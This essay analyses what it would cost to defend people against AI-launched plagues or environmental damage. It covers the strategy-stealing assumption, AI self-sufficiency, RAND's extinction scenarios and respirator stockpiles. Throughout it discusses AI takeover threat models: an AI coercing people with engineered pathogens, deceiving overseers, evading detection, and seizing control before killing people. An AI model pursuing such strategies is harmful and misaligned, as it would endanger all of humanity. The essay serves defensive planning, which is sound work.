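# The Cost of Defending People and the Biosphere Against Attacks That Do Not Harm Machines

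## Why people need a defense that machines do not

To survive, people need breathable air, clean water, a steady supply of food and freedom from deadly infection. Computers and robots need none of these, although they depend on infrastructure such as power plants and chip factories. This difference matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. An AI system hostile to people could spread a disease or damage the environment and lose little by it, while people would have to pay for protection or die.

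An unaligned AI pursues goals that conflict with what people want. An aligned AI acts on behalf of a person or group, called its principal, and in their interest. For a defense against plagues and poisoned air, the principal is humanity as a whole.

No such conflict has taken place. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. An AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. However, Axios added that some AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

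### The strategy-stealing assumption

How much human frailty matters depends on how a long competition between people and unaligned AI would go without it. The usual starting point is an argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If humans controlled 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controlled 1%, humans would not be guaranteed at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future, because a small player with a better strategy could outgrow everyone else.

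The strategy-stealing assumption rules this out. It is the claim that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI can use an analogous one and gain about as much. "Stealing" means copying. If the unaligned AI finds a way to make money, an aligned AI can do the same and put the money in its own account. Christiano also requires the influence to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

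The step from copying to 99% relies on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, n players each choose an action and receive a nonnegative share of a fixed prize, with the shares adding up to 1. The games are symmetric, meaning that shares depend on the players' actions and not on their identities, so two players who swapped actions would swap shares. Under the theorem, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected (k − 1)/k of the prize if it knows how its opponents choose their actions.

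Here is the proof for k = 100, where the unaligned AI has 1% of the players. The humans split into 99 groups, each the size of the AI's group, and each group independently chooses its actions the way the AI does. By symmetry, all 100 groups expect an equal share of the prize, so the 99 human groups together expect 99% of it.

The real world fits this model only loosely. Taylor pointed out that the best way to gather resources depends on one's circumstances, so it is not obvious how to copy a rival in a different position. Christiano also doubts that the assumption is strictly true, but he treats it as a good enough approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers a failure of alignment the most important, since people who can build smart AI but not aligned AI would have no aligned AI to copy their rivals for them.

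A commenter under Christiano's essay had trouble seeing how the world would reach a 99 to 1 split of resources. This commenter usually worried that people would fail at alignment, deploy the systems anyway and lose most of the resources to them. The split could still come about if people mostly solved alignment and somebody then built an unaligned system by accident or out of malice. The cost of defense is worth working out for that case, because masks and air filters would be unlikely to change the result if unaligned AI already held nearly everything.

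### Human fragility

Human fragility is fourth on Christiano's list. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, the field's stock example of a goal with nothing human in it, could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or to wreck the ecosystems people rely on. Humans cannot make the same threat in return, because a plague does not harm machines. The game is then no longer symmetric in the theorem's sense, because the same action has a different effect depending on who takes it.

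An aligned AI must keep its principal alive both because people want to live and because its goal is defined by reference to that person. A paperclip-making AI can store a complete description of its goal and copy it to many computers, and killing people would leave that description intact. An aligned AI has no complete description of what people want, because people have not worked it out themselves. Its goal is closer to "do what this human wants", which, as Christiano observes, is a simple description only if the human is available. If the person died, the AI might still have its computers and money, but it would have lost the source of its instructions.

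The reason for asking for flexible influence was to leave people time to form their preferences. If a person died first, an AI that knew them well could perhaps make a good guess from memory, but it would be guessing at preferences they had not yet formed. Christiano hedges here too, saying that people "may" need to survive, since it might be possible to store some of them and revive them later.

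In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labor, the values that direct it, and what is valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Because these roles can be separate, AI could take over all the labor in the world and still work toward human ends. But the people whose values direct the AI are largely the same people it protects, so an attacker who kills them destroys both what the AI was protecting and the source of its directions.

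Carlsmith lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" as a "unique vulnerability" of good values, but he spends only one line on it and writes far more about hypothetical agents that consume resources as fast as they can. Neither he nor Christiano quantifies this vulnerability. Christiano mostly expected people's attachment to their own short-term welfare not to make a large quantitative difference, because it is mostly compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources, but he was not confident.

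Instead of copying the minority, a majority can also stop it from doing harm. Protection against a plague does this, but it costs money that could have gone toward gaining influence. Christiano gives a rough estimate for a related problem. If the AI puts everything it has into influencing the long-run future and humans put in only a tenth, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. The same arithmetic applies to defense. Suppose the AI has 1 unit of resources and humans have 99. If protection took nine tenths of the humans' resources, they would have 9.9 units left to compete with, and the AI's share would rise to about 9%. If protection took one tenth, they would have 89.1 units left, and the AI's share would be 1.1%. This leaves out growth, which would compound the loss over time, but it shows why the size of the burden matters more than its existence. The cost of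 defense includes only the extra spending that an attacker forces on people, not the food and housing they would pay for anyway.

### Two classes of attack

Attacks that hurt people but largely spare machines either use pathogens or change the environment, meaning the air, climate, soil or water.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, described how he and two colleagues tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. They considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but not ordinary climate change, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. However, some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly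 than carbon dioxide, and the team judged that deliberately mass-producing them could leave nowhere to live.

Environmental harm of this kind does not require hostile intent. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a story about automated companies that trade more and more with each other and less and less for the benefit of people. None of them sets out to kill anyone, but over time they deplete or destroy things that people need and machines can do without, such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Defending against such companies would involve much of the same physical work as defending against a deliberate attacker, but it would probably be easier because they would not search for gaps in the defense.

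A defender therefore has to guard people's bodies, food, air and water. Each of the two classes of attack can threaten more than one of these. One pathogen can reach people through the air or the water supply, while another can kill their crops without making anyone sick. A change in the climate would do much of its damage through harvests and water supplies.

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms that could threaten people and ecosystems at once. They would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life. Nobody has yet created any mirror life (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*). Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and could spread through the environment with few natural predators.

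### Why dispersal helps the species and burdens the defender

Killing every human being would be very hard, mostly because people are so numerous and widely dispersed. Vermeer calculated that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team thought that near-total lethality was probably achievable, and that the main obstacle to killing everyone would be communities isolating themselves once they understood what was happening. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to keep operating after society had collapsed, without people to run the machines for it.

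In a long contest, however, the defender has to protect almost everyone, not just prevent extinction, and dispersal makes that harder. If only eight hundred thousand scattered people survived, they would not control 99% of the world's resources in any useful sense, and an AI that served humanity would have lost nearly everyone it served.

In 2025, 45% of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in cities, according to UN DESA, the United Nations department that tracks population. Its study *Urbanization at a Turning Point* (2025) covers more than 12,000 urban settlements with at least 50,000 inhabitants. Another 36% of people lived in towns and 19% in rural areas, according to SunStar's *Nearly half of global population live in cities*, which reported on the same study. Equipping every city on Earth would therefore still leave out about 4.5 billion people, about 1.6 billion of them in the countryside,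 where deliveries are slow and each one serves few households. A contagious disease spreads from person to person at no further expense to the attacker who released it, but someone has to make, ship and replace every mask.

### Three kinds of cost

The cost of a defensive measure can be one-off, per-person or per-area. A one-off cost does not depend on how many people need protection. Designing a vaccine, for example, costs no more for eight billion people than for eight thousand. Per-person costs, such as those of doses, masks and home filters, rise with the population. Per-area costs rise with the amount of land, water or air that the defender has to watch or treat. A measure can have more than one kind of cost, as a vaccine does when its one-off design cost is followed by the cost of vaccinating each person.

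If F stands for the one-off costs, p for the cost per person, N for the number of people, a for the cost per square kilometer and A for the area in question, then

total cost = F + pN + aA.

At an invented price of $100 per person, protecting 8.2 billion people would cost $820 billion. The same price per square kilometer, applied to the roughly 149 million square kilometers of land on Earth, comes to only about $15 billion. But $100 would do little for a square kilometer of forest. It might pay for a share of a sensor, but it would not keep microbes out of the soil.

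The balance between the terms also changes over time. If the economy grows faster than the population and prices stay the same, all of these costs shrink as a share of income. But prices may rise, because an attacker that grows richer can force the defender to buy better protection for the same people and land.

Adamala and colleagues considered several countermeasures against mirror bacteria, including mirror-image antibiotics and crops engineered for resistance. They thought these might offer some limited or local protection but were very unlikely to stop the bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems, mainly because nobody could apply them throughout the ecosphere on a sufficient scale. A society might well be able to afford the research for such an antibiotic, and perhaps a course of treatment for every patient, but still be unable to pay for treating the soils, rivers and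 forests where the bacteria would go on multiplying.

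## What an attack would cost the machines that launched it

In Christiano's argument, an AI loses almost nothing by releasing a plague, because a microbe cannot infect a chip. But the plague might kill the people who run the AI's power plants or sell it spare parts. The attacker's losses therefore include human labor and trade as well as direct damage to its machines. A pathogen does almost no direct damage, so the attacker's losses depend mainly on how much its machines still need people.

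Changing the environment would also do some direct harm to the machines. A hotter planet, for example, would make chips and power plants harder to cool. But machines can run in places where people cannot live, so an attacker might accept the damage.

### The people who keep AI running

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, defined the point at which machines would stop needing people in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

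Just to stay switched on, such a population would have to repair and eventually replace its power supply, its buildings and its chips. It could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that, it would need robots to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centers. Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could do all this would destroy itself too.

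Nobody seems to have counted the people who do this work today. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that there are tens of millions, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, stressed how widely scattered they are. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots there cannot.

Lee also doubts that machines could learn all the work from manuals. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the equipment and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn an unfamiliar job by trial and error. Both answers describe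 future systems, so an AI that attacked too early would still lack this knowledge.

A plague would also kill workers an AI depends on. If it killed half the world's population at random, it would kill about half the technicians in the chip factories, and production might stop well before that many had died.

### Robots in late 2026

DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), citing the market research firm Counterpoint, reports that more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter. Sellers's *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) cites a separate count by the research firm IDC of almost 25,000 in the first half of the year, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025.

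Most of these robots do not do work that an AI would need to survive. According to IDC, about 70% of first-half shipments went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centers. Counterpoint put the first-half total at about 22,000 robots, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, or roughly 4,000 robots between them (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*).

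Those robots have narrow jobs. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoids from the company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months before Figure retired them. Sellers notes that each deployment of this kind covers one task in one controlled area. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses, but over four years and only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Moving boxes is much simpler than repairing a lithography machine.

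IDC expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to pass 750,000 by 2030, up from about 50,000 in 2026, which is close to a doubling every year. If the doubling continued, the total number shipped would pass 10 million in 2033 and 30 million in 2035. This is a generous estimate of how quickly enough robots could be built, since it assumes that each robot replaces one worker and none wears out.

Durability is one of Lee's main objections. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a failed elbow motor adds to the repair work it was supposed to do. He also expects companies to keep pairing cheap, specialized robots with people who do the last 1% of the job, because that costs less than a humanoid. Such an industry could be 99% automated and still stop if its workers died.

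Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about whether robots are limited by their AI or their hardware. If the limit is AI, as Cotra suspects, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. She also considers a route without humanoids, in which AI directs laboratory research until it can build tiny self-replicating machines. Lee thinks this technology could plausibly take decades to develop.

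Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 shipments are some evidence against him, but robots in showrooms and laboratories provide little information about repair costs.

The need for skilled workers may fall before the need for workers in general. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a phase in which AI directs large numbers of people doing physical labor, followed by fully autonomous robot factories. In the first phase, an attacker could use untrained survivors if it could get them to cooperate, though Lee thinks such a society would still need tens of millions of people.

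### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer's RAND team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, encountered the same dependence in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tried to disprove a hypothesis that rested on people being too adaptable, numerous and dispersed to wipe out. They worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and what it would need to succeed with each. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and they did not ask whether an AI would want to try. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they doubted a probability of extinction would be useful to policymakers.

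The team considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war: a government could give AI a role in its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or an AI could gain unauthorized control. None led to extinction. Even if the warheads fell where there was most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Nuclear war would also be a poor choice for an attacker that wanted to spare machines, since the explosions would destroy power lines and data centers.

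The team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Even after a disease that killed 99.99% of people, an AI would have to find and kill the 800,000 or so survivors. By then, the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down," according to a passage of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The survivors would be fewer than a tenth of the lowest figure that fits Cotra's guess, and few of them would know how to run a chip factory.

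The scenario in which an AI mass-produces potent greenhouse gases came closest to refuting the hypothesis. These gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and the team estimated that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could in principle make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat, but they were unsure what part AI would play in it. An AI would also have to hide the production from international monitoring.

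From the three scenarios the team drew four capabilities that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

They concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. The last capability is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency but somewhat easier to reach. To cause extinction, the machines would only have to keep running until the last survivors were dead, and stockpiled parts might be enough for that. To gain anything afterward, they would need a self-sustaining industry.

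I doubt the requirement of an extinction objective holds in general.

The team found that none of the three scenarios it studied could happen by accident. But it did not study the slow depletion in Critch's story of automated companies, which could happen without being intended.

### Extinction and defeat

Axios notes that some people use AI "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The difference matters here because the strategy-stealing assumption is about influence over the long-run future, and humanity could lose all of that influence while eight billion people were still alive.

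The Existential Risk Observatory centered its reply to RAND on this point. It argued that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. Once an AI was in control, the Observatory argued, it could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. The Observatory also objected that RAND had no reason to expect a far more intelligent system to limit itself to three known threats.

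The reply is right that defeating people is easier than exterminating them. An AI that wanted obedience would not need to hunt down isolated communities or do without human maintainers, because people who surrender can go on working. The Dutch, for example, kept their farms and ports running under occupation. Such an AI would therefore not have to meet two of RAND's four requirements, the extinction objective and survival without people.

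The Rotterdam example is weaker as evidence of how easily an AI could take control. The German army had already overrun much of the country when the bombs fell, so the bombing that killed 1,150 people only completed the conquest. People also surrender because they expect to live, so they would have much less reason to give up if they believed the victor meant to kill them later.

An AI in secure control could spend decades building robots and factories until it no longer needed human labor, and only then kill people. Waiting is riskier while humans and their aligned AI still hold 99% of the resources, because they could discover the unaligned AI or outgrow it.

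### When an attack is cheap

Leaving retaliation aside, Christiano's premise holds in full for an AI that already controls a self-sustaining industry. A plague would not damage its machines or take away labor it needed. The AI might lose some trade with people, but that trade would be worth less and less as robots became cheaper than human workers.

The attacker has to own the industry it depends on, or be able to seize it. An AI with 1% of the world's resources probably buys most of what it uses from those who hold the other 99%. Even if it employed no people itself, it would run short of chips and parts once its suppliers' workers died.

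Until AI can sustain itself without people, the premise that such attacks do not harm machines is only partly true, and the harm depends on the size of the attack. In late 2026, a plague that killed most of humanity would ruin the AI that released it. An outbreak in one region, or a disease of one crop, could do people great harm while leaving most of the AI's supply chain intact. An AI that would not outlast its victims is therefore less believable when it threatens to kill everyone, but it can still credibly threaten limited harm.

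An attacker that depended on human workers could also try to protect them. If it relied on 10 million people and could shield each for the invented $100 used earlier, it would pay $1 billion, compared with the defender's $820 billion. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and truck drivers, so the attacker might have to shield ten times as many people, but it would still pay less than an eightieth of what the defender would. Sheltering 100 million people in secret would be very hard, though it would get easier as the number of people the attacker needed fell. Cotra wants researchers to track that number because an AI that needs only hundreds or thousands of people could rely on a small group of defectors or captives.

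None of these losses would restrain an AI that did not care what happened after the attack, such as one built purely to kill. They would restrain an AI with long-run goals, but less so as automation spreads, including automation that people pay for themselves. If humans and their aligned AI built factories that could run without workers, those factories would survive a plague, and an attacker that seized them would not need to build its own.

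## Keeping pathogens out of the lungs with masks and respirators

An attacker that owned a self-sustaining industry would have little reason of its own not to release a plague, so people would have to keep the pathogen out themselves. In *The Four Pillars* (October 2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), proposed four defenses: protective equipment such as masks, biohardening, early detection and medical countermeasures. Biohardening means fitting buildings with barriers, filters and sterilization to keep pathogens from the people inside. Medical countermeasures are vaccines, drugs and other treatments, and they take the longest to arrive. The other three defenses would keep people alive and essential industries running until then.

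Snyder-Beattie thinks that equipment, buildings and detection could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. He allots under $500 million to respirators, $5 to $10 million a year to buildings and under $100 million a year to detection, which comes to about $750 million over the roughly 27 months before the deadline. That would not pay for a worldwide defense, because the respirators would protect only critical workers in the United States, and the money for buildings would pay for a tested guide to emergency retrofits, not for the fans and filters.

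### Why a barrier works against an unknown pathogen

A vaccine or drug usually works against a particular pathogen, so the defender has to guess which one is coming or wait until it arrives. Snyder-Beattie doubts that any list of threats could be complete against a determined adversary, and notes that most lists would have left out mirror bacteria. But every pathogen has to enter the body to make someone ill, and a filter can stop it even if nobody has identified it.

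In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, Snyder-Beattie used a thought experiment to explain whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If an attacker and a defender can each release something into a box with one person inside, the attacker probably wins. If ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first, the defender can build a wall and save most of the others. Real people are spread out like the ten, and microbes cannot get through walls. Snyder-Beattie added that good defenses might make biological weapons less appealing to a future AI, and that the AI would also have less to threaten people with.

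Breathing is the hardest route of infection to block. People can boil water, cook food and disinfect surfaces, but they cannot stop breathing for more than a few minutes. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes, while skin is dry and resists infection well. Wealthy countries have largely controlled waterborne diseases but still suffer pandemics of respiratory ones. Droplets can also infect people through the eyes, but goggles or a plastic visor are easy to improvise, unlike a good respirator.

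### Five kinds of equipment

The protection factor of a mask is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 10 lets in a tenth of the particles, and a factor of 100 lets in 1%. Snyder-Beattie compared five kinds of equipment, spreading the cost over six months of use:

| Equipment | Cost per person per day | Price per unit | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
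| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | under 10 |
| Disposable N95 | 25–50 cents | 50 cents–$1 | 10–100 |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 10–50 cents | $20–$80 | 100–1,000 or more |
| Powered respirator | $5–$15 | $600–$2,500 | about 10,000 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | $50–$100 | $2,000–$10,000 | about 1 million |

An N95 is a close-fitting disposable mask. An elastomeric respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece that seals against the skin and holds replaceable filters. A powered respirator uses a fan to push filtered air into a mask or hood.

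Elastomeric respirators are the best option because they protect better than N95s at a similar or lower daily cost. One set of filters can last six months in ordinary air, whereas the daily cost of N95s is based on using a new mask every two days. In very dusty workplaces, the filters may need replacing every month, which adds 30 to 60 cents a day. Powered respirators protect far better but cost 30 to 50 times as much per day. The air tank of a hazmat suit costs about $5 to refill and lasts an hour at most.

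Estimates of the savings from reusable respirators vary widely. An older proposal from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, compared 480 N95s per healthcare worker, at about $240, with one elastomeric respirator and three filters at $40, a ratio of about six to one (Relias Media's *OSHA proposes a formula for pandemic stockpiles*). More recently, Walker, Straus and colleagues (2024), in *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection*, cited yearly pandemic costs of $62.50 to $392.50 for N95s and $30 to $180 for an elastomeric respirator, a ratio of about two to one.

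The difference in the number of masks is much larger. A model described in the National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) projected that in a severe pandemic, healthcare providers would need either more than 6 million disposable respirators or slightly more than 10,000 elastomerics for every million people in the population. The US national stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022. At one a day, they would have lasted the country's roughly 50 million essential workers less than 11 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. An equivalent supply of elastomerics would take up about 1.5% as much warehouse space.

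### Two masks between two people

If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks with a factor of 100, the infected person's mask lets out 1% of the particles and the healthy person's mask lets in 1% of those. Only one particle in 10,000 gets through both, so the combined factor is 100 × 100 = 10,000.

Snyder-Beattie applied this number to measles, one of the most contagious diseases. He estimates that under typical workplace conditions, a person with measles infects at most one other person every four minutes on average. A factor of 10,000 would extend the four minutes to 40,000, which is 28 days of continuous contact or 83 eight-hour shifts. If only the healthy workers wore masks, the factor would be 100 and the time would be less than seven hours.

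An engineered disease could be more contagious than measles. But the amount of aerosol people can breathe out is limited, and Snyder-Beattie believes this limit would make a factor of 10,000 sufficient even in the worst case of spread between people. When both people wear masks, the protection multiplies only if the masks also filter the air they breathe out. Many elastomeric respirators have a valve that releases this air unfiltered, though some newer models do not.

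### What enough respirators would cost

The price of a stockpile depends mostly on how many people have to leave home to keep power, water, food and hospitals running. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the United States has 12 to 45 million of these critical workers. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) estimates 27 million, with a 90% interval of 14 to 48 million.

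The low end is for a country where almost everything has shut down. Restaurants and shops are closed, people have food delivered, and only half of essential energy workers and a fifth of essential healthcare workers go in to work. The high end includes every essential farm and healthcare worker and about 40% of workers in industry and services. After allowing for replacements and for workers who could manage with an N95, Mulhall and colleagues concluded that the country would need 33 million elastomeric or powered respirators.

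At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion, less than a B-2 bomber. Snyder-Beattie's target is 30 million for under $500 million, or under $17 each, which is below current US prices. The Federation of American Scientists gives a range of $20 to $40, and Walker and colleagues recommended an initial purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, or about $50 each.

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10. The mask he demonstrated comes out of its mold as one piece of medical-grade silicone, so nobody has to assemble the facepiece. Food-grade silicone would be cheaper, one filter might replace two, and larger production runs would lower the price further. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make elastomeric respirators for less than $5.

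Nobody seems to have made a careful count of the world's critical workers. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, guessed a billion. Mulhall and colleagues' central estimate is 8% of the US population, and the same share of the world's 8.2 billion people is about 660 million. Scaling up 45 million US workers by population instead gives about 1.1 billion. Since poorer countries need more people to grow the same amount of food, a billion is a reasonable number to use.

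| Who gets a respirator | All at $17 | All at $50 | 90% elastomeric at $50, 10% powered at $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million US workers | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 40 million US workers | $0.7 billion | $2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 1 billion critical workers worldwide | $17 billion | $50 billion | $105 billion |
| All 8.2 billion people | $139 billion | $410 billion | $861 billion |

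The last column accounts for people who cannot wear an elastomeric respirator because a beard breaks the seal, or because religious dress or a medical device can get in the way. Walker and colleagues report that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific therefore recommended that powered respirators make up a tenth of government stockpiles. For a billion workers, 900 million elastomerics at $50 each would cost $45 billion and 100 million powered respirators at $600 each would cost $60 billion, so protecting a tenth of the workers would cost more than protecting the rest. At $2,500 per powered respirator, the combined total would be $295 billion. Snyder-Beattie's $500 million would not cover the people who need powered respirators even in the United States, where 3 million of them would cost at least $1.8 billion.

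Respirators also expire. The Federation of American Scientists gives a shelf life of ten years for many facepieces and five for filters, while Snyder-Beattie says that testing of his preferred model suggests twenty. Replacing a billion $50 respirators every ten years would cost $5 billion a year, plus about $1 billion a year to give each one a new $10 set of filters halfway through. An attacker can choose when to act, so the defender would have to keep paying for as long as the threat lasted.

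### Fit and training

A protection factor of 100 assumes people wear the mask properly. Air usually gets in around the edges instead of through the filter, and elastomerics outperform N95s mainly because they leak less there, according to modeling presented at a meeting that Walker and colleagues reported on. Participants thought elastomerics were easier to fit well, but that a good fit could be harder to get and keep outside hospitals, where workers have less help.

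Snyder-Beattie says his preferred model fits 90% of faces on the first try, without training. He is promoting the mask, so independent trials with untrained power plant or warehouse workers would be better evidence. Hospital trials are encouraging but less relevant, because hospital staff are used to wearing respirators. A participant at the same meeting said that elastomeric and powered respirators had given staff at several US medical sites more protection and comfort than N95s, with fewer injuries.

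In the measles example, if nine tenths of workers got a factor of 100 and the rest got only 10, the average mask would let through 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of particles, and the average pair of masks about 1 in 2,800. An infected worker would cause at most one new infection every 23 shifts instead of every 83. That is still a long time, but if two people with badly fitting masks worked side by side, that interval would drop to less than seven hours.

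Some researchers prefer powered respirators for this reason. *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection*, an essay by MIT researchers in The Latecomer, argues that fit-testing every essential worker during a pandemic would be impractical. In a powered respirator, a fan keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air tends to leak out instead of in. *Innovating Respirators*, a preprint on lessons from Covid-19, describes the ideal respirator as durable, affordable, comfortable, easy to use and able to fit everyone, and concludes that none exists yet.

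US rules could also slow the distribution of elastomeric respirators, because an employer who hands them out normally has to run a full respiratory protection program, including medical evaluations. OSHA has relaxed such rules in past pandemics, and the Federation of American Scientists wants it to announce in advance when it would do so again. In 2025 OSHA proposed dropping the medical evaluation for N95s and loose-fitting powered respirators, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026), but that change would not cover elastomeric half-masks.

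Child-size respirators matter less for a stockpile meant for workers, since children would stay at home, but children make up a large part of the world's 8.2 billion people. The Canadian charity shop EBSECan lists some child-size elastomeric respirators. A baby could not wear one safely and would need a protected room instead.

### Whether workers would wear them and show up

Elastomerics muffle speech, look intimidating and collect condensation. Even so, a 2016 survey of 1,152 healthcare workers found that they preferred elastomerics to N95s in high-risk situations, and in a larger survey in 2021 about half preferred an elastomeric or powered respirator, according to Walker and colleagues. Snyder-Beattie expects people to put up with these drawbacks if infection means almost certain death. He thinks Covid-19 killed many people but was not deadly enough to make everyone take drastic precautions.

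Fear can also keep people away from work. Mulhall and colleagues note that during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-hit districts, largely because people were afraid of infection. *Securing Civilization Against Catastrophic Pandemics* warns that societies will collapse if too many essential workers die or refuse to work. Stockpiled masks therefore help only if workers trust them enough to leave home.

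### Getting respirators to people

Snyder-Beattie wants most of the world's critical workers to have access to an elastomeric respirator within 24 hours of an emergency. One commenter doubted that FEMA, the US disaster agency, could manage this, because the masks would have to be stored in the right places, matched to the people who needed them and guarded in transit. Another suggested the Defense Logistics Agency, which already runs a national distribution network. Neither Snyder-Beattie nor the two commenters gave a price for delivery.

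The US Postal Service delivers about 24 million packages a day, so it would need more than a day to mail out 30 million respirators, even if it carried nothing else. Storing them at workplaces in advance would be quicker, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes that employers keep one for each critical worker. Each respirator takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug. However, somebody would have to check that thousands of employers kept their supplies up to date.

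Poor countries would have a harder time getting enough respirators. China and the United States make most of the world's supply, and Mulhall and colleagues expect most other countries to run short as well. Some protective equipment imported during Covid-19 also failed to meet national safety standards, according to the National Safety Council. Snyder-Beattie suggests that a philanthropist could buy a stockpile for all of Norway for $50 million. For a poor country with the same population, $50 million would be a much larger share of national income, so richer countries would probably have to pay for much of its stockpile.

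### Stockpiles in late 2026

With about 13 months left before the end-2027 target, the United States is far from having enough respirators. Mulhall and colleagues estimated that hospital, military and national stockpiles held about 1.5 million elastomeric, powered and military respirators, and that including those held by manufacturers, retailers and private workplaces would bring the total to 7.1 million. They based their figure for elastomerics in the national stockpile on a 2021 purchase, so they probably left out the roughly 2.7 million that two federal departments bought in 2023 and 2024. Adding those brings the total to just under 10 million, less than a third of the 33 million needed.

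There seems to be no public record of a larger government purchase in 2025 or 2026. In 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was still urging the government to put reusable respirators in the national stockpile (*Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies*). ProEquip, a group funded by Coefficient Giving, is working toward a stockpile for US essential workers. In *Biosecurity Strategy* (October 2026), Scharfman and Strahle called current biological defenses inadequate and said the teams needed to deploy better ones did not exist.

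Increasing the number of respirators from 2.7 million to 30 million by the end of 2027 would mean buying about 2.1 million a month, nearly as many as the two departments bought in two years. Mulhall and colleagues' market assumptions imply ordinary US sales of roughly 2 to 7 million elastomeric respirators a year. Manufacturers would have to expand quickly, and the target looks unlikely to be met unless somebody places a very large order soon.

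### When the air itself is contaminated

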